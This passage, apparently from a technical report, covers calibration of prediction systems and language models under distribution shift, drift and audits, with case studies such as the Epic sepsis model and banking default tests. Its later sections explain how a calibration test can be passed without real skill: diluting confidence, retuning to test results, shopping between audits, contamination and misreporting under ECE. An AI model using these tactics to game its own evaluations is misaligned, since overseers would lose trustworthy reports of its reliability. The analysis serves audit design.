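If the classifier now flags 17% of people, π is 10%. Black-box shift estimation works this way, using only the classifier's outputs and its past error rates.

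The method fails if those error rates have changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but glare from a new camera makes the classifier flag 20% of healthy scans instead of 10%. The share of scans flagged rises to 26%, and the formula gives a prevalence of 23%. The operator would then raise the estimated share of flagged people who have the disease from 47% to about 70%, when the true share has fallen to 31%.

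*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of detecting such changes without labels, using small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as news topics. Each simulated stream had 200 ordinary items, followed by 200 of which some or all came from a changed population. When only the frequencies of the topics changed, alarms based on the model's confidence or on its internal representation of the text went off in at most 1% of streams. A test that compared the frequencies of the predicted topics with their usual frequencies detected a full change in 95% of streams for one model and 99% for another, after about 36 items. But it also went off in at least 94% of streams when the subject matter changed, so an operator can't tell from an alarm whether the prevalence formula applies.

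### Language models on other languages, subjects and tasks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. Later researchers cite it as evidence that recalibrating a model after training works poorly when the data change. Several papers from 2026 show that the effect can be large in language models.

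In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) calibrate a model without an answer key. They ask it each question twice, record whether the two answers agree, and fit the model's confidence to the rate of agreement. A simple version adjusts the model's token probabilities, while a fuller version learns a new score from the model's internal state. Using PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems, they fitted the method on one group of languages and tested it on another. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.135 for unadjusted token probabilities, 0.081 for the simple version and 0.076 for the fuller one.

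The simple version did much worse when Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one collection of mathematics problems and tested it on another. Its ECE was 0.140, compared with an average of 0.045 when both sets came from the same collection. Unadjusted token probabilities had an ECE of 0.101, so recalibrating on the wrong population was worse than not recalibrating. The method's distribution-free guarantee covers agreement between answers, not correctness, and Zollo and colleagues point out that a distribution shift voids it.

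CALIBER, the training method described earlier, gave low calibration errors on mathematics problems like those in its training. Finlay and colleagues also tested the trained models on other kinds of questions. The larger model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA (science questions), 0.111 on TriviaQA (general knowledge) and 0.399 on SimpleQA (short factual questions). Much of the SimpleQA error reflects the difficulty of the questions, since accuracy fell from 82% on the mathematics problems to 5% on SimpleQA and confidence did not fall nearly as far.

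Their results also show that two systems can have similar calibration on the original test but not on a new one. On the mathematics problems, the larger model's ECE was almost the same with CALIBER as with CoCA-lite, the simplified rival method. On GPQA, it was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.190 with CoCA-lite. With CoCA-lite, the model's accuracy on the four sets was 83%, 61%, 62% and 5%, and each time its ECE almost exactly equaled the difference between its accuracy and 80%, as it would if the model stated about 80% confidence on every question. An assessor who had also looked at resolution could have predicted that this model's calibration would not hold if the difficulty changed.

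Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that models are often best calibrated early in training, and that further training adds little accuracy but makes them overconfident. Their method saves an early version of the model and penalises the final version for departing from the early version's predictions. Llama3-8B, trained this way on the school science questions in ARC-Easy, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017 on ARC-Easy but 0.125 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. With ordinary training, the errors were 0.065 and 0.254. The method therefore roughly halved the error on the unfamiliar task, but that error was still about seven times the error on ARC-Easy.

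| System | ECE on its own kind of task | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities adjusted by agreement | 0.045 (mathematics) | 0.140 (other mathematics problems) |
| CALIBER, smaller model | 0.028 (mathematics) | 0.093 (GPQA), 0.082 (TriviaQA), 0.296 (SimpleQA) |
| CALIBER, larger model | 0.022 (mathematics) | 0.025 (GPQA), 0.111 (TriviaQA), 0.399 (SimpleQA) |
| Llama3-8B with early version as anchor | 0.017 (ARC-Easy) | 0.025 (SciQ), 0.093 (ARC-Challenge), 0.125 (CommonsenseQA) |
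| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning and temperature scaling | 0.038 (four mixed tasks) | 0.077 (MMLU), 0.128 (bank queries), 0.167 (financial news) |

The last row comes from Saeed and colleagues. The rows are not comparable with one another because they are based on different bins and sample sizes. The models are also small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently. But most systems would have met a tolerance of 0.03 on their own kind of task, and nearly all would have failed it elsewhere. The exceptions, GPQA for CALIBER's larger model and SciQ for Llama3-8B, were not obvious beforehand.

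### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers then found AUROCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

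Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that several of these studies also found poor calibration, and suggest some reasons. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The definition of sepsis also differed. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Part of the gap therefore came from the change in definition, which Epic could not have found by testing more patients with the same codes.

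Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUROCs were similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, but the meaning of a given score varied widely between systems. The table shows the alert threshold each system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

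| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert score | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept ignoring scores below 37 would miss many more cases than before. In all four systems, the percentage of flagged patients who had sepsis was lower than the alert threshold, although staff could easily read the scores as percentages because they run from 0 to 100. The gap arises partly because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and the study counted a patient as flagged if any of those scores crossed the alert threshold. Anyone claiming that such a model is calibrated would have to specify whether the claim covers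 each score or each patient's highest score.

Local fine-tuning probably helps, but it also means the four health systems ran four different models, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. They report calibration only in plots in their article's supplement.

Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that leads a doctor to order both can help create the label that confirms it. With other outcomes, a correct 60% warning can instead lead to treatment that prevents the illness, which makes the model look overconfident. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small in their study. But no test on past records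 can measure this effect, because doctors created those records before the alerts existed.

### Calibration drift

A model's calibration can worsen over time even if the model stays in the same hospital. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls this calibration drift and attributes it to changes in patients, disease prevalence and health policy. Its main example is EuroSCORE, a formula for estimating the risk of death from heart surgery, which soon became outdated because surgical results improved quickly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the gap between predicted and actual death rates grew from 1.5 percentage points in 2001 to 4.8 in 2011. Calibration can also drift when a model's inputs are measured in a new way, and *Continual updating and monitoring* cites nine real examples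 of this.

Differences between places can be as large as differences between years, and an average may hide them. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which researchers tested on 10,014 patients from 12 studies. On average, the model predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which is nearly perfect. But the 95% confidence interval for this ratio ran from 0.79 to 1.32. With 1,897 cases, sampling error alone would give a margin of only about 4% either way, so most of the interval's width must come from differences between the studies.

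### Partial remedies and their assumptions

Standard conformal prediction requires the later cases to come from the same population as the calibration sample. Reweighted conformal prediction relaxes this for input shifts. It gives each error in the calibration sample the weight

weight = how common such inputs are now ÷ how common they were in the sample

and then, for 90% coverage, picks roughly the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. Suppose half of the sample came from an old camera and half from a new one, and the new camera now takes 80% of the scans. Its errors get a weight of 1.6 and the old camera's a weight of 0.4. An assessor can use the same weights to recalculate the ECE for the new mix.

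Unequal weights make the sample less informative. In this example, 1,000 labelled scans provide about as much information as 735 equally weighted ones. If the new camera had taken 1% of the scans in the sample and now took 90%, the same 1,000 would provide about as much information as 12. If it had taken none of them, no weights could make up for the missing scans. The method also assumes that the operator can estimate the weights accurately from unlabelled inputs and that there has been no concept shift. Rudner and Toner warn that users of conformal prediction often can't tell when its assumption has failed.

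Developers can also run stress tests on deliberately altered data. Xie and colleagues trained image models on clean photographs, then measured the models' ECE on versions with increasing amounts of noise, blur, compression and changed brightness. Saeed and colleagues reordered, reworded and removed options that a model could choose from. Such tests are informative if the system meets similar changes in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco. Engineers who know that it will also drive in Boston can collect data on snow, but they can't collect data on conditions no one has thought of. Rudner and Toner conclude that no one can verify in advance how a system will estimate its own reliability in untested conditions. A developer can still list the altered conditions it has tested and claim calibration for each, which adds a known set of conditions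 to the declared population.

Sample sizes for stress tests should be chosen as carefully as those for the main test. In one of Saeed and colleagues' experiments, the ECE of a recalibrated model rose from 0.018 to 0.070 when the options appeared in a different order. But the 0.070 comes from only 204 items, few enough that chance alone can produce an ECE of several hundredths.

Another approach is to have the system abstain when an input is unfamiliar or its confidence is low. Saeed and colleagues trained a separate score to predict errors, then used labelled cases to choose a threshold at which the error rate among answered items should be no more than 10%. On nine shifted sets of items, with three training runs each, the smaller model exceeded 10% in 5 of 27 tests and the larger one in 3. The cost was that they answered only 38% and 56% of the items. A rule based on conformal prediction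 answered more, at 54% and 74%, but exceeded the limit in 14 and 9 tests. (Conformal prediction promises a rate of coverage, not a limit on errors among the cases a system chooses to answer.)

Abstention works only if the system shows some doubt when it is wrong. On the bank queries and the financial news, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's most confident answers (the top 5%) were wrong. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, the two models abstained only 36% and 17% of the time. A score based only on an input's unfamiliarity, measured as its distance from the reference data, distinguished wrong answers from right ones about as well as a coin toss. *Trust Issues* (2020) concludes that uncertainty estimates don't reliably identify unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

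Monitoring with fresh labels is the only one of these methods that can detect a pure concept shift. The operator regularly draws a random sample of recent cases, has specialists label them, and compares the results with the system's stated confidence. She can't just repeat an ordinary test every week, because if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly calibrated system has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

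Sequential methods allow repeated checks, and one of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a system states 90% confidence, so that 10% of its answers should be wrong, and the operator wants to know if the error rate reaches 20%. She keeps a running total, adding 0.85 for each wrong answer and subtracting 0.15 for each right one, and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. At an error rate of 10%, the total tends to fall by 0.05 per labeled answer, and at 20% it tends to rise by 0.05. If she sets the alarm to trigger when the total reaches 5, she will get a false alarm roughly once in 2,500 labels and detect the change after about 80 to 100. At 20 labels a week, she will get a false alarm every two or three years and detect the change after four or five weeks, during which users continue to act on overstated confidence.

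This calculation assumes that labels arrive promptly and come from a random sample of use. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. If a company has people check only its system's low-confidence answers, it gets no labels for the high-confidence answers, which users rely on most.

### Changes the provider makes

The provider can cause a shift itself by updating the model, rewriting its instructions or giving it new tools. An update can make a system more accurate but harm its calibration, so a provider that checks only accuracy can miss the harm. When Finlay and colleagues trained their larger model with rewards for right answers only, its calibration worsened on other subjects as well as on mathematics. On GPQA, its accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but its calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.25 to 0.40. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose from 53% to 57% and its ECE from 0.30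 to 0.42.

Smaller changes can also affect calibration. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, adding an option that nearly duplicated an existing one lowered the accuracy of an untrained small model from 73% to 59% and raised its ECE from 0.18 to 0.28. A company that adds a category to its customer service menu makes a similar change. Giving a chatbot a search tool could instead make it underconfident, if it answers more questions correctly but states the same confidence as before.

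Unlike a change in patients, a change made by the provider has a known date, so the provider can test the new version before releasing it. If the correct labels depend only on the inputs, as with the retinal scans, the provider can reuse the old test set with almost no extra work. For free text, someone has to grade the new version's answers. Reusing a test set to choose between many versions makes the chosen version look better than it is. A company that builds its product on another company's model may not learn about an update until after it has taken effect.

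A retest also has to be large enough. After updating their smaller model for several new tasks, Saeed and colleagues used 160 labelled items per task to choose new abstention thresholds, again aiming for at most 10% wrong answers. The model got 11.6% of its answers wrong on the original tasks. On the financial news, it answered only 5 of 400 items and got 2 wrong.

### How long a test result remains valid

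A simple estimate of how long a calibration result will hold is

time valid = tolerance ÷ drift rate

If the tolerance is 0.03 and calibration error grows by 0.01 a year, the result is good for three years. This assumes that the system starts with no error. If it doesn't, its initial error has to come off the tolerance first. EuroSCORE's gap grew by about 0.33 points a year. With a tolerance of 3 points, the simple formula gives nine years, but the gap was already 1.5 points at the start, which leaves four and a half. (Three points would also be a lax tolerance for an operation that kills only a few patients in a hundred.)

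A system that barely passes its test has no room for drift. If the assessor wants the retinal claim to hold for a year and expects a drift of 0.01, she has to test against a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.03. She would then need about 11,250 scans instead of 5,000 to give a perfectly calibrated system the same 97% chance of passing.

The drift rate is seldom known before release, because measuring it takes labelled cases from several points in time, and a new product has no history of use. Drift in an older product may be a poor guide, since the two products may rely on different inputs. Even after release, the estimate is imprecise. For example, if an operator labels 5,000 cases a year for two years, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy grows by 0.01, the 95% margin of error on that change is about 0.016 when accuracy is near 80%. The true drift could be zero or as high as 0.026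 a year. At the higher rate, it would use up a tolerance of 0.03 in about 14 months.

The formula also assumes that error grows steadily, which may be reasonable for gradual improvements in surgery. But a new camera, a revised definition of disease or a model update can raise the error to the tolerated limit in a day. An expiry date based on past drift therefore can't replace a new test after such a change.

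## Whether a system can pass a calibration test without knowing much

Suppose 4% of the patients in the retinal system's declared population have the disease. A developer who knows this can write a program that ignores the scans and gives every patient a 4% probability. The program has no calibration error and no resolution. A developer who doesn't know the figure can usually estimate it to within about 1.2 percentage points from 1,000 labelled cases, which is well inside a tolerance of 0.03.

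*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) notes that a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, so calibration alone does not make forecasts good. System A uses the same base-rate strategy. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example in which dry and rainy days alternate. The table adds scores for three ways of forecasting those days.

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | ECE | Brier score |
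|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who always says 50% would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.03, while the one who says 10% and 90% would fail, even though the second one's forecasts are far more useful. Testing within named groups makes the base-rate strategy only a little harder, because the developer needs a rate for each group or combination of groups but the program still doesn't have to use the scans.

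### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

The base-rate strategy requires at least one fact about the population, but statisticians and economists have also asked how well a forecaster could do with no facts at all. That work began with Dawid's theorem about coherent Bayesians, people whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who update them as each outcome arrives. He proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The result applies to the days with a forecast of 30%, and to any other endless series of days picked without looking at their outcomes. Each forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the outcome given everything known so far, so the forecaster expects the errors to cancel out.

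Dawid found this disturbing, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible forecaster would rule out being so. He added that the problem is harmless for a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use it tentatively and change it when its predictions fail. The theorem also doesn't justify trusting a system just because its probabilities are consistent with one another. In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane observed that someone who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

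Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) conclude in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, for a set of events whose order carries no information, a forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated only if he regards the events as independent. Suppose a model's accuracy on a new subject is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Without feedback, its best estimate of the chance that each answer is right is 70%, but over 1,000 answers that estimate will probably be about 10 points too high or too low.

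### Foster and Vohra's forecaster

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of rainy and dry days, but he has to choose some of his forecasts at random. If he didn't, an opponent who controlled the weather could work out each forecast in advance and make it wrong, for example by sending rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Oakes (1985) described a subtler opponent, who responds to a forecast of 70% by making rain 30% likely.

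Foster and Vohra's later survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game:

1. Fix the number of days, and allow only forecasts of 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The opponent chooses the weather, the forecaster chooses a forecasting rule, and the forecaster's loss is his calibration error.
2. Suppose the opponent has to announce a strategy first, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. Over enough days, his calibration error will be small.
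3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves in such a game doesn't matter if both sides may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a single random strategy that does equally well against every opponent, including one whose plans he doesn't know.

The proof shows that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an explicit one. Suppose the allowed forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each the midpoint of a bin. If the frequency of rain after one of these forecasts lies inside its own bin, the forecaster uses that forecast again. If there is no such forecast, the forecaster finds two neighbouring ones, with rain too frequent after the lower and too rare after the higher. Such a pair must exist because rain can't be too rare for the lowest bin, which starts at 0%, or too frequent for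 the highest, which ends at 100%.

Suppose a forecaster has given a 35% chance of rain on some days and a 45% chance on equally many others, and it rained on 45% of the first group and 35% of the second. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts. Rain would worsen the record of the lower forecast and improve the record of the higher one by the same amount, and a dry day would do the opposite. The expected change in the total error is therefore zero whether or not it rains, and over time both errors shrink towards zero as a share of all days.

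With twenty bins, the calibration error eventually falls to about 0.025 or less, which would meet the tolerance in the retinal claim. The excess above that level can shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that no strategy of this kind can reduce the excess faster in general.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

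*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a weak test, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by forecasting a 100% chance of rain whenever the average forecast so far is too low, 0% whenever it is too high, and 50% when it is exactly right.

They then prove that the same is possible for every test that rarely rejects an expert who states the true probabilities and that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes seen so far. If such a test passes every truthful expert at least 95% of the time, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes, however much data the tester collects. The proof again uses a game in which the forecaster could do well if he knew his opponent's strategy.

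A tester can avoid this result in principle by requiring a complete theory in advance, including statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, the chance of rain the day after is 80%". In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But their *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) shows that such a forecaster can still avoid rejection for any number of periods chosen beforehand. Every real audit ends after a fixed number of cases, so requiring a complete theory helps little in practice.

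### Why a pre-release audit is different

These forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast. An audited system usually scores every test case before it could see any labels, so it can't use earlier results to correct later scores. If it gives each scan a 50% probability when 4% of patients have the disease, the gap is 0.46 and the system fails. Pre-release tests therefore still have some value despite the theorems. A system that passes a well-designed test on a random sample probably has scores that match the frequencies in the population, although those scores may contain no information beyond the base rate.

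Random sampling alone would not stop an ignorant system from passing if the system received feedback. Dawid describes a forecaster who, after r rainy days out of n, states a probability of rain of (r + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A program that learned each patient's diagnosis before scoring the next could use the same formula. After 98 patients, of whom four had the disease, it would state 5%, and its figure would approach the true rate as it scored more patients. Olszewski and Sandroni prove more generally that an ignorant expert can delay rejection even if the tester knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

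An assessor therefore has to keep labels from the system during the test. A language model gets the feedback these strategies need if it answers a series of questions in one conversation and each answer is graded before the next question. A product also gets this feedback if its operator keeps recalibrating it after release. If the product's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the operator lowers its stated confidence to match, a monitor that tracks only calibration error may not show the drop.

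### Tuning to the test

Developers can also exploit a calibration test without getting any feedback during it. Suppose a developer knows from its own data that half of the questions are hard and half are easy. The system states 90% confidence on the hard questions but gets 80% of them right, and it states 100% confidence on the easy ones and gets them all right. The developer could make an honest correction by lowering the confidence on hard questions to 80%. But it could instead lower the confidence on easy questions to 90%, so that the system states 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time.

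| Version | Confidence, hard questions | Confidence, easy questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| Honest correction | 80% | 100% | 0 | 0.080 |
| Diluted | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |

The diluted version passes, although it is as overconfident on hard questions as before and no longer tells users which answers are certain.

A developer can use test results the way Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses outcomes. Suppose an assessor tests 1,000 cases in ten equal bins and reports the accuracy in each. If the developer replaces the scores in each bin with that accuracy, a second test on the same cases will show an ECE of exactly zero. But the new scores include that sample's chance errors, so the true ECE is about 0.032, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases.

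A developer can also take many tests and report the best result. If a single audit has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a given system, the chance that at least one of 20 independent audits approves it is 64%. To keep the total risk across all 20 at 5%, the assessor must limit each audit's risk to about 0.25%, which requires about 2.9 times as many cases for the same margin of error.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question but gets only 80% of new questions right. If it has memorised the answers to three quarters of the test, its measured accuracy is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 80% = 95%, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the test even though its calibration error on new questions is 0.15.

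### Measures that reward the truth

Some calibration measures give even an honest developer a reason to misreport. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. ECE fails this condition. Suppose a forecaster knows that 100 events each have a 45% chance of happening and another 100 each have a 55% chance. If she reports those probabilities, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.040. If she reports 50% for all 200, chance errors in the two groups partly cancel and the average drops to about 0.028, so she looks better calibrated by withholding information.

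According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, all earlier measures reward some misreporting when a tester calculates them from a random sample. The paper's remedy relies on the fact that variances of independent outcomes add. Suppose the tester sums the differences between outcome and score in each bin, squares each total and adds the squares. Chance then contributes p(1 − p) on average for each event with probability p, whichever bin the event is in. In the example, chance contributes 49.5 whether the forecaster uses two levels or one, so she gains nothing by merging them.

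This works for a batch of forecasts made without feedback, as in an ordinary audit. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with feedback, no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. The paper describes a forecaster who faces a series of fair coin tosses, then a series of certain tails, then a series of certain heads. Suppose each series has 100 tosses and the fair coin lands heads 56 times. The forecaster can lower her ECE from 0.02 to zero by falsely saying 50% for 12 of the tosses she knows will be tails, because her 50% forecasts then cover 112 tosses, of which exactly 56 are heads.

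The impossibility matters little in practice, because the possible reward for lying can be made to shrink almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. Gokul and colleagues do this by subtracting an allowance for chance error from an existing measure and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. But a program that gives everyone the base rate of 4% still passes under a truthful calibration measure, because it really is calibrated.

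### Adding a proper scoring rule

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors more severely. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 2.3 at 90%, compared with 0.98 and 0.81 under the Brier score.

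A proper score exposes both the base-rate strategy and the diluted system, but only if the assessor has something to compare it with. Foster and Vohra point out that the best possible logarithmic score depends on how random the outcomes are, which the tester doesn't know. They consider proper scores good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one. An assessor can at least compare a system with its own base rate:

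skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ score for always stating the overall accuracy)

System A's skill is zero, System B's is 19% and System C's is about −5%. The diluted system's skill is also zero, and the honest correction's is 11%.

The assessor should name one scoring rule in advance rather than require a good result under every proper rule at once. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that a measure based on the worst result over all proper rules is not truthful. Neither high skill nor a low Brier score proves calibration.

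An assessor can also compare a system with a rival. Foster and Vohra describe a "cross-calibration" test by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast made by the others. For example, Systems A and B might answer the same questions equally well, but A gives 70% to the answers to which B gives 90%. If 90% of those answers are correct, A is 20 points off. The test works only if the rival is informative. Foster and Vohra also report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that forecasters who are all ignorant can still pass such comparative tests.

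### Requiring a minimum resolution

A minimum resolution would also exclude System A. Olszewski and Sandroni provide some theoretical support for such a rule. Their test fails forecasters who stay too close to 50% too often, and passes the others only if their forecasts make the observed outcomes much more probable than coin tosses would. If a forecaster makes 20 yes-or-no predictions at 80% confidence and 16 are right, his forecasts make the outcomes 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47 times as probable as coin tosses would. If only 10 are right, the ratio is about 0.01. With enough data, someone who knows the true probabilities will probably pass, while any strategy an ignorant forecaster uses risks failing on some sequence of outcomes.

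But the rule also rejects some honest forecasters. If the outcomes really are coin tosses, the right forecast is always 50%, which the tester has excluded beforehand. Similarly, a medical system may have low resolution because the scans contain little information about the disease. A regulator therefore can't set one minimum resolution for all tasks, and would need evidence of what is achievable on each.

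Meeting a low minimum for resolution is weak evidence that a system knows much. If the disease affects 1% of younger patients and 7% of older ones, and the two groups are equally large, a program that looks only at age has a resolution of 0.0009. Chance also inflates resolution. On 1,000 cases with an accuracy near 80%, scores assigned at random to ten levels have a resolution of about 0.0014. An assessor could build the age-based program and require the real system to beat it by more than chance would explain.

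### Secret and freshly collected tests

An assessor can keep either the pass criteria or the test cases secret. Foster and Vohra argue that secret criteria don't stop a forecaster who gets feedback from passing, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. Olszewski and Sandroni add that the forecaster must know how likely each test is, since no single strategy is guaranteed to pass them all. In an ordinary audit, secret cases matter more, because they prevent both memorised answers and tuning to a particular sample.

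A secret test set becomes less secret each time it is used. When an assessor sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, and even a pass or fail result gives some information about the labels. Collecting new cases after the developer has frozen the system avoids both problems, but specialists would have to read 5,000 new scans for every retinal test. New questions may also be harder or easier than those in the declared population, especially if someone writes them for the test instead of sampling them from use.

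Testing on new cases doesn't prevent a system from passing by predicting the base rate. The program that gives every patient a 4% probability would also pass on 5,000 new scans, as long as the prevalence stayed the same.

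## How banking and medicine already check stated probabilities

A bank that gave every borrower the same default probability could be perfectly calibrated, like the program that gives every patient a 4% chance of disease. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, therefore expects banks to check separately whether a model ranks borrowers correctly and whether its probabilities match how often borrowers default, according to its current guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). Medical statisticians make the same distinction. Both fields have compared stated probabilities with outcomes for decades, and their experience shows what such checks need to work.

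### Default probabilities in banking

Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on their loans. Under the international Basel rules, a bank may use its own models to calculate how much, if its supervisor approves them. The bank sorts borrowers into grades and states a probability of default (PD) for each grade, the chance that a borrower in that grade will default within a year. A lower PD usually reduces the capital the bank must hold, so the bank gains by understating PDs.

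EU law requires banks to base each probability of default (PD) on the long-run average of one-year default rates. The ECB expects the data to cover at least the latest five years and to contain a representative mix of good and bad years. It also has banks compare their long-run average with a reference figure, usually based on 2008 to 2018, and justify any lower result. A PD therefore estimates an average over the economic cycle, and the default rate in a recession will be higher than even a correct PD.

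The checks rely on detailed definitions. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) count only borrowers who were not in default at the start of the year, and count each one once, however often they default. They exclude "technical defaults", which arise from data errors or failed payment systems when the customer has met the contract. They also leave out borrowers whose ratings are more than 12 months old, but require the bank to report how many there were and how many defaulted. Without that reporting requirement, a bank could improve its result by letting the ratings of its worst borrowers lapse.

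### A test with 1,000 borrowers

Suppose a bank states a 1% annual probability of default (PD) for a grade with 1,000 borrowers, so it expects ten defaults a year. If the PD is right and defaults are independent, 16 or more borrowers will still default in about 5% of years. A supervisor who questions the PD at 16 defaults will raise a false alarm in those years.

The ECB uses a close relative of this calculation, the Jeffreys test. With N borrowers and D defaults, the bank reports

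p-value = F(PD)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The tester starts from a standard neutral assumption about the true default rate and updates it with the year's defaults. The p-value is then the probability that the true rate is below the stated PD, so a small value suggests that the PD is too low. *Proving prediction prudence* (2020) describes the same test as building an interval for the true rate and checking whether the PD falls inside it. In the example, 15 defaults give a p-value of about 0.06 and 16 give about 0.04.

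The test is one-sided. If only two of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the p-value would be close to 1 and the bank wouldn't have to explain the low number. The PD in the test also includes any safety margins the bank has added. A good result is therefore evidence that the bank isn't understating risk, which is what a supervisor worried about losses wants to know, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. A doctor choosing between treatments would need a test that detects errors in both directions.

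The test is weak at this sample size, even for its own purpose. If the true default rate were 1.5% instead of the 1% the bank claims, the chance of seeing 16 or more defaults in a year would be only about 43%.

Banks run the test on every rating grade and on the whole portfolio. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* warns that if a bank tests twenty grades separately, it will probably reject at least one correct probability of default (PD). The usual remedy is a joint test such as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which adds up the squared gaps between expected and actual defaults, each divided by its variance, and compares the total with a single threshold.

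### Correlated defaults

A recession or a collapse in house prices hits many borrowers at once, so defaults are not independent. In *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, Tasche (2003) considers the ordinary binomial test unreliable for this reason and derives alternatives from the model behind the Basel rules.

In that model, each borrower has a hidden level of financial health that depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. Borrowers default when it drops below a certain point. If ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' financial health, then

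default rate in a given year = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × y) ÷ √(1 − ρ) )

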